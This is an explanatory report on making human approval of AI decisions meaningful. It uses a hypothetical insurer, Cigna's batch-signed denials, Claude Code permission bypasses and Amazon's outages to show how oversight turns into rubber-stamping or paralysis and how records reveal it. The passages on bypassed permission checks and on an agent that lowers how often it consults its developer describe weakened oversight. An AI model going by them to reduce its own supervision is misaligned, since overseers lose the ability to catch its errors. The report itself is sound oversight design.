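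Two larger or longer comparisons suggest the same thing, but their participants also chose for themselves whether to use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, while those who had not asked solved 3.86. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and found that those whose practice showed signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except among programmers linked to elite competitions.

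Pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that organisations should likewise require people who oversee AI to practise without it, rather than rely on each person's good intentions. None of the studies above tested whether such practice helps approvers catch more errors, but it would take the insurer little time. If its five claims handlers answer the three questions about every refusal, they have about five hours a week left between them. That is enough to assess two claims from the original documents, at two and a half hours each, or about 20 a year per handler.

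The insurer could compare these assessments with the AI's recommendations for the same claims and have a second handler examine any disagreement. Claimants would still benefit from the AI's accuracy, and the insurer would learn something about the AI's error rate. The handlers should practise only what approval requires, which is weighing medical evidence against the policy, and can leave drafting letters to the AI.

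New handlers need more practice than 20 claims a year, since they have no earlier skill to maintain. For their first three months, the insurer could have them assess claims without recommendations but let them ask an AI what a medical term means or how an exclusion works.

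## Finding rubber-stamping and paralysis in the records

After a few months, the insurer can use its records to check whether approval is working. Its software stores when each request arrived, how long the reviewer had it open, what she decided and what reason she gave. Some patterns in these records strongly suggest that people are approving without understanding, and others suggest that review has become so slow that work is stalling. However, the records can't prove that a reviewer understood a decision.

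| Record | Possible sign of rubber-stamping | Possible sign of paralysis |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Too short to read the essential documents | Far above the time set aside |
| Seeded errors | Approvers miss most of them | Approvers stop them, but also stop many sound decisions |
| Overrides | Far fewer than the known number of errors | Approvers send most files back |
| Stated reasons | The same sentence appears in many files | Long reasons that mainly protect the writer |
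| Queue age | A backlog vanishes without extra staff | The oldest requests keep getting older |
| Bypasses | People permit whole classes of action they haven't studied | People switch the review off |

### Why an approval rate proves little

Many organisations measure the share of recommendations that their reviewers approve. Suppose 1% of recommendations are wrong, so 1,000 of them contain ten errors. Three reviewers could have these results:

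| Reviewer | Approval rate | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stops every error and nothing else | 99% | 10 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 |
| Sends back ten files at random | 99% | 0.1 on average |

If 1% of files should be rejected, a perfect reviewer and one who rejects 1% at random both approve 99%, while someone who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. A manager who demanded a lower approval rate would mostly get more random objections.

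The rate is more useful for comparing reviewers who receive similar files. The insurer's five claims handlers each review 120 disability refusals a month. If the software assigns the files at random and four of the handlers send back about 5%, an equally critical fifth handler would have about a 0.2% chance of sending back none. If she does send back none, her manager has a good reason to look at her other records, but the other four may still be objecting to the wrong files.

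### Reading time and Cigna's denials

In 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A person reading 250 words a minute can read five words in that time, and the reviews add up to about 100 hours.

The system, called PXDX, was much simpler than a language model. It checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis and flagged any that didn't match. According to former employees, the company's doctors then signed the denials in batches without seeing any patient records. One former doctor said that 50 denials took about ten seconds. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would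 have taken about ten years of full-time work.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that patients had already been treated before the reviews, which decided only who paid. But it did not answer detailed questions about the numbers, and its account of the system's purpose doesn't explain how a doctor could examine a claim in 1.2 seconds. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna members have since sued in California, alleging that the company broke a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review.

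Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed the system, said that requiring doctors to review each rejection would be an "administrative hassle" and that the list only identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. If he is right about the list, his argument supports rule approval. Doctors could have studied the list, tested it on old files and taken responsibility for it, and Cigna could have told patients that no doctor had looked at their individual claims. But insurance rules in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so Cigna may not have been allowed to do this.

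Cigna could have detected rubber-stamping from the scorecards it sent its medical directors every month, which showed how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. But a company that uses such scorecards to measure productivity will see 1.2 seconds per case as good performance.

To use review times as a warning, the insurer needs to know how long the reading takes. If the bus driver's file has 6,000 words, reading all of it takes 24 minutes. An experienced handler can skip much of it, so the insurer should set the minimum lower. The decision brief and the two most important medical reports might total 1,000 words, which take four minutes to read, so a handler who approves the refusal in 90 seconds can't have read them all.

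A time above the minimum proves much less, because she may have opened the file and gone to lunch. If the insurer rewarded long reviews, more reviewers would leave files open without reading them. The insurer should therefore use the minimum only to find reviews that were impossibly short. It should also look for several approvals in the same second, which suggest batch signing.

### Planting errors to measure detection

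The insurer can measure its handlers' detection rate with seeded errors taken from the 100 old refusals that its doctors and claims specialists have found to be mistaken. Someone outside the team changes the names and dates in a file and puts it in the queue. If the handler approves the refusal, the software records a miss and sends no letter. If she sends it back or orders a new examination, the software records a catch and tells her it was a test, so she doesn't spend time following it up.

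The insurer should tell its handlers that it plants errors, but not when. Handlers who know about the tests are less likely to feel tricked, and if knowing makes them more careful, real claimants benefit too.

A seeded refusal takes as long to review as a real one, about 48 minutes including the three questions. The handlers have five hours a week left between them, which they could use to assess two claims without the AI. If they assess only one that way, they have time for three seeded refusals a week, or 150 a year. Three extra wrong files a week among about 150 real refusals should not make them much more suspicious.

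Suppose the handlers stop 60 of the 150, or 40%. The true rate is then probably between 32% and 48%. If the insurer had decided beforehand to suspend the AI's refusals if the rate fell below 60%, it now has to suspend them. A single handler who stops 12 of her 30 also has a rate of 40%, but her true rate could easily be anywhere from 25% to 58%. After a year of tests, the insurer can therefore judge its whole review process, but it can't reliably rank the five handlers.

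The rate also depends on which errors the insurer plants. If every planted error confuses two examination dates, the handlers will learn to check dates, and their results will improve while they go on accepting the AI's reading of "unable to work". The insurer should plant several kinds of error, report the rate for each and add new kinds found through successful appeals, although it still can't plant mistakes that nobody has thought of.

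The insurer chose a weekly sample of 199 refunds because it assumed that reviewers notice half of the errors. It can test this assumption by adding ten seeded errors, refunds that it knows are wrong, to the sample each week, which adds 20 minutes of review. If reviewers notice only 30 of the 100 seeded errors over ten weeks, the sample has to grow to 332 to keep the same chance of finding a real error. The seeded errors must not count towards the four errors that stop all refunds.

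Board votes are too rare and too important for this method. A false growth figure in the real proposal could mislead a director long after the insurer corrected it, so the test at level 4 has to be the second person's questions.

### Overrides and stated reasons

An override is a decision to reject or change the AI's recommendation. If the insurer knows roughly how many recommendations are wrong, it can use the number of overrides to tell when handlers are missing many errors. Suppose specialists re-examine a random sample of the AI's recommended refusals, including those the handlers stopped, and find 5% wrong. If the AI recommends 600 refusals in a month, about 30 should be wrong. If the handlers override six, they have stopped about 20% of the errors at most. Even 30 overrides would not prove that they had caught every error, because some of the refusals they overrode could have been correct.

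The insurer should count overrides separately for each stakes level. Its engineers review 800 software changes a month, of which about 16 are faulty. If they reject 40 changes while the handlers overrule six refusals, a combined total of 46 would hide the shortage of overrides at level 3. The engineers may be rejecting changes because they dislike the style, or because rejecting takes one click while a handler has to write a page to overrule a refusal.

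Corrections outside the approval screen are also evidence of oversight. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, Claude Code users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts, mostly by asking for corrections after it had finished a turn. Anthropic's users reject only 3% of permission prompts. The two figures come from different samples and measure different things, but they suggest that people who seem passive on the approval screen may be correcting the agent elsewhere. Many of these corrections probably express a preference or a change of plan, so the 50.2% isn't a detection rate either.

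Reading approvers' reasons takes longer than counting overrides, but the insurer learns more about what they considered. A colleague can read 20 reasons a month and check whether each would fit another file equally well. "The medical evidence supports refusal" would fit hundreds of files, while "The surgeon's letter of 28 May describes recovery from an operation that the examining doctor could not have known about" fits only one and is a reason to stop the refusal.

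A specific reason can still be a bad one. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that showed Nick van Terheyden, a physician, lacked vitamin D. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. Van Terheyden objected that he could hardly document a deficiency without the test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Anyone who considered what the test was for could have seen the problem with the second doctor's reason.

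Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial, so the number of successful appeals is a poor measure of how many denials were wrong.

### Queue age and bypasses

The most direct sign of paralysis is the age of the requests still waiting. With the three questions, the five handlers can review about 31 refusals a day. If 35 arrive each day, the queue grows by nearly four a day and reaches 75 files after 20 working days. That backlog may not alarm anyone, since it is only about two and a half days of work. But if the handlers take the easy files first, the bus driver's file may have waited the whole month. The insurer should therefore track the age of the oldest file at each stakes level as well as the average age.

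A queue that shrinks suddenly deserves as much attention, because rushed reviews will look like progress to a manager who checks only the queue. To clear the 75 files in a week while 35 more arrive every day, the handlers would have to review 250 files in 125 hours, or one every 30 minutes. Unless the insurer hired somebody or fewer claims arrived, they must have shortened their reviews or skipped the questions.

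The age of the queue doesn't reflect requests that bypass it, so the insurer also has to count bypasses. Claude Code users start 25% of their interactive sessions with the permission checks off. In June 2026, Anthropic also found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule, which lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

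An allow-rule is a form of rule approval, and a narrow one can be sensible. An engineer who has watched the agent run the same harmless test 50 times learns nothing from approving it again. But Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as allowing any Python program to run. A Python program can delete files, so a person who writes such a rule has approved far more than she has examined. If both figures are shares of all active users, almost everyone with an allow-rule had a very broad one.

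These figures suggest that the prompts required more attention than many people would give. They don't measure how much harm the bypasses did, and some users may have switched off the checks in an isolated test environment where little could go wrong. According to Anthropic, engineers at the payroll company Gusto were bypassing the checks out of fatigue until Gusto adopted the automated classifier.

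The insurer should also look for less obvious bypasses, such as refunds just below €100, emergencies declared late on Friday, and changes to the claims system labelled as spelling corrections. If one team bypasses a check, the insurer should talk to that team, but if half of all employees do, the check itself probably needs changing.

### When people move from approving to monitoring

People who approve fewer actions individually may still be paying attention. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, experienced users approved everything automatically in more of their sessions, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* interprets this as a shift to stepping in when something seems unusual. The longest unsupervised sessions now exceed 40 minutes.

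Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds that the shift is gradual, which suggests that trust builds over time. It also notes that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some users may simply have changed a setting they never liked. The Decoder gives the interruptions less weight, stressing that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones. In *SWE-chat*, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts whether they wrote some of the code themselves or left all of it to the agent, so people who delegate everything can evidently still read the results.

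A person who often interrupts the agent might still miss a serious error. The insurer can test for this by planting one. Suppose an engineer stops approving each change and instead watches the releases to the first 500 customers. A test change could trigger a warning on her screen without affecting any customer. She is monitoring if she stops the release before it reaches the next group of customers. If she doesn't find the warning until the next morning, the release has been running without oversight, even if she interrupted many harmless changes that week.

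### What Amazon required after its outages

Amazon's retail website had several serious failures in early March 2026, including one that stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, and reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

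Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. It told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes. It also says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

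Other evidence suggests that Amazon's managers were more worried about AI than these statements imply. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an early version of a document for the meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference beforehand. Treadwell also wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

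That friction seems to have been a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical retail systems. According to NDTV, which cites a Business Insider report on internal documents, engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deploying them. The accounts conflict less if this requirement covered every change to those systems, with or without AI help, because Amazon could then truthfully deny that it had a special rule for AI while still requiring more approvals.

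| Reported requirement | Amazon's position |
|---|---|
| Senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | Denies it |
| Two reviews for changes to about 335 critical retail systems, for 90 days | Does not mention it in its published correction |
| Peer review for access to live systems at its cloud business, after an earlier incident | Announced it |

Amazon announced the peer review in an earlier reply to the Financial Times, which had linked a fault at its cloud business to an AI coding tool. Amazon blamed incorrectly set access rights, which could have caused the same fault with any tool or none.

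If the insurer copies anything from this, it should tie extra review to the importance of the system, as the reset reportedly did. A rule for "AI-assisted" changes depends on engineers reporting that they used AI, and it might have missed the wiki incident. The AI had only given advice there, so a senior engineer looking for AI-written code would have found none. The engineer's record should therefore include the advice she relied on and where it came from.

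The number of sign-offs also wouldn't show whether a second review worked. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that two of the outages lost Amazon 120,000 and 6.3 million orders, so it had good reason to accept some delay. But Amazon had also laid off about 30,000 corporate employees since October. If the insurer required two reviews with a smaller staff, it would need to track how long changes waited and how soon the second approval followed the first. A gap that is regularly under five seconds is too short for the second person to have reviewed the change.

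### Raising and lowering a level

A run of good decisions is no reason to lower a stakes level. If the AI made no mistakes in 1,000 disability refusals, the next wrong one could still cost somebody her home. What a good record can justify is less frequent or shorter review, as far as the law allows. The insurer could use rules like these:

| What happens | What the insurer does |
|---|---|
| An error does more harm, or stays hidden longer, than the raters expected | Raises the stakes level at once and rates the decision again within a month |
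| Approvers stop fewer seeded errors than the agreed minimum | Suspends the AI's recommendations for that kind of decision until a change to the review has passed a new test |
| Two approvers miss the same kind of error | Adds it to the likely errors that approvers must know, and changes the brief |
| Outcomes are good for six months and detection stays above the minimum | Tries lighter review for three months, with seeded errors |
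| A new safeguard limits the harm, such as a smaller first release | Rates the stakes again and may lower the level |

Evidence of good outcomes has to come from checking the results, because people can approve a long run of changes without reading them. Suppose the insurer's engineers want to let corrections to the website's wording go out without their approval. If somebody has checked 300 such corrections after release and found no faults, the insurer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are faulty. It learns almost nothing from 300 approvals if nobody checked what happened afterward.

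The same problem affects software that adjusts its own supervision. *Hedwig* (2026) presents a prototype coding agent that records when a developer approves, rejects or edits its proposals and uses this history to set how often it consults the developer. This could spare a careful developer many pointless questions. But if a tired developer approves everything, the agent could start consulting her less, just when she is least likely to notice a mistake. Its designers have not yet tested it with users. The insurer could let such a system consult people more often automatically, but should require a good result on seeded errors before letting it consult them less.

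Supervision can increase automatically. If its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The insurer's refund rule has a similar automatic pause.

Every increase in review should have an end date, as Amazon's reported 90-day reset did. Managers readily add approvals after an incident but hesitate to remove them in case another incident follows. Without end dates, a company would keep adding approvals after each failure until it was paralyzed. After 90 days, the insurer should keep the extra review only if it has caught errors that the ordinary review missed.

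A drop in incidents after the extra review begins is weak evidence that the review helped. If 16 faulty software changes are normal in a month, chance alone can easily produce eight or 24. The month after one with 24 will usually be better even if the insurer does nothing. The insurer would learn more by applying the extra review to a random half of its systems and comparing the two halves.

### Changing the system before blaming the approver

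A handler who approves a wrong refusal is easy to blame because her name is in the record. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a 2019 paper quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, Elish argues that a person in a highly automated system may bear "the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails.

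Cigna's medical directors signed the denials, but, according to former employees, the company had built a process in which they saw no patient records, and it measured their speed every month. Replacing one of the directors would have changed little. In its account of the wiki incident, Amazon mentions a "user error" but also admits that its own systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have. That admission is more useful for preventing the next outage, because other engineers will also follow bad advice at some point.

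If the handler approved a wrong refusal of the bus driver's claim, the insurer should therefore first find out whether

- she had 45 minutes for the file, or a queue that left her ten
- the brief showed her the surgeon's letter
- she could have stopped the refusal without a penalty or much extra work
- her colleagues would have made the same mistake.

The insurer can test the last point by giving the same file, under a different name, to the other four handlers. If three of them approve it too, the insurer needs to change the brief, the training or the AI. If all four stop it, the handler may need help with this kind of claim or may just have had a bad day, and the insurer would need more than one file to tell which.

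The third point depends on managers. Dan Leiva, an AI adviser interviewed in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, thinks approvers need the authority to stop a decision without penalty, because otherwise nobody will "push the red button".

Elish's idea doesn't excuse every approver. Suppose a handler had enough time, a good brief and a manager who welcomed objections, but pasted the same reason into 40 files without opening them. She is responsible for those approvals, and the insurer can reasonably stop her from approving claims. But if her manager had seen the 90-second review times for six months and done nothing, he shares that responsibility, and so do the executives who rewarded him for the short queue.
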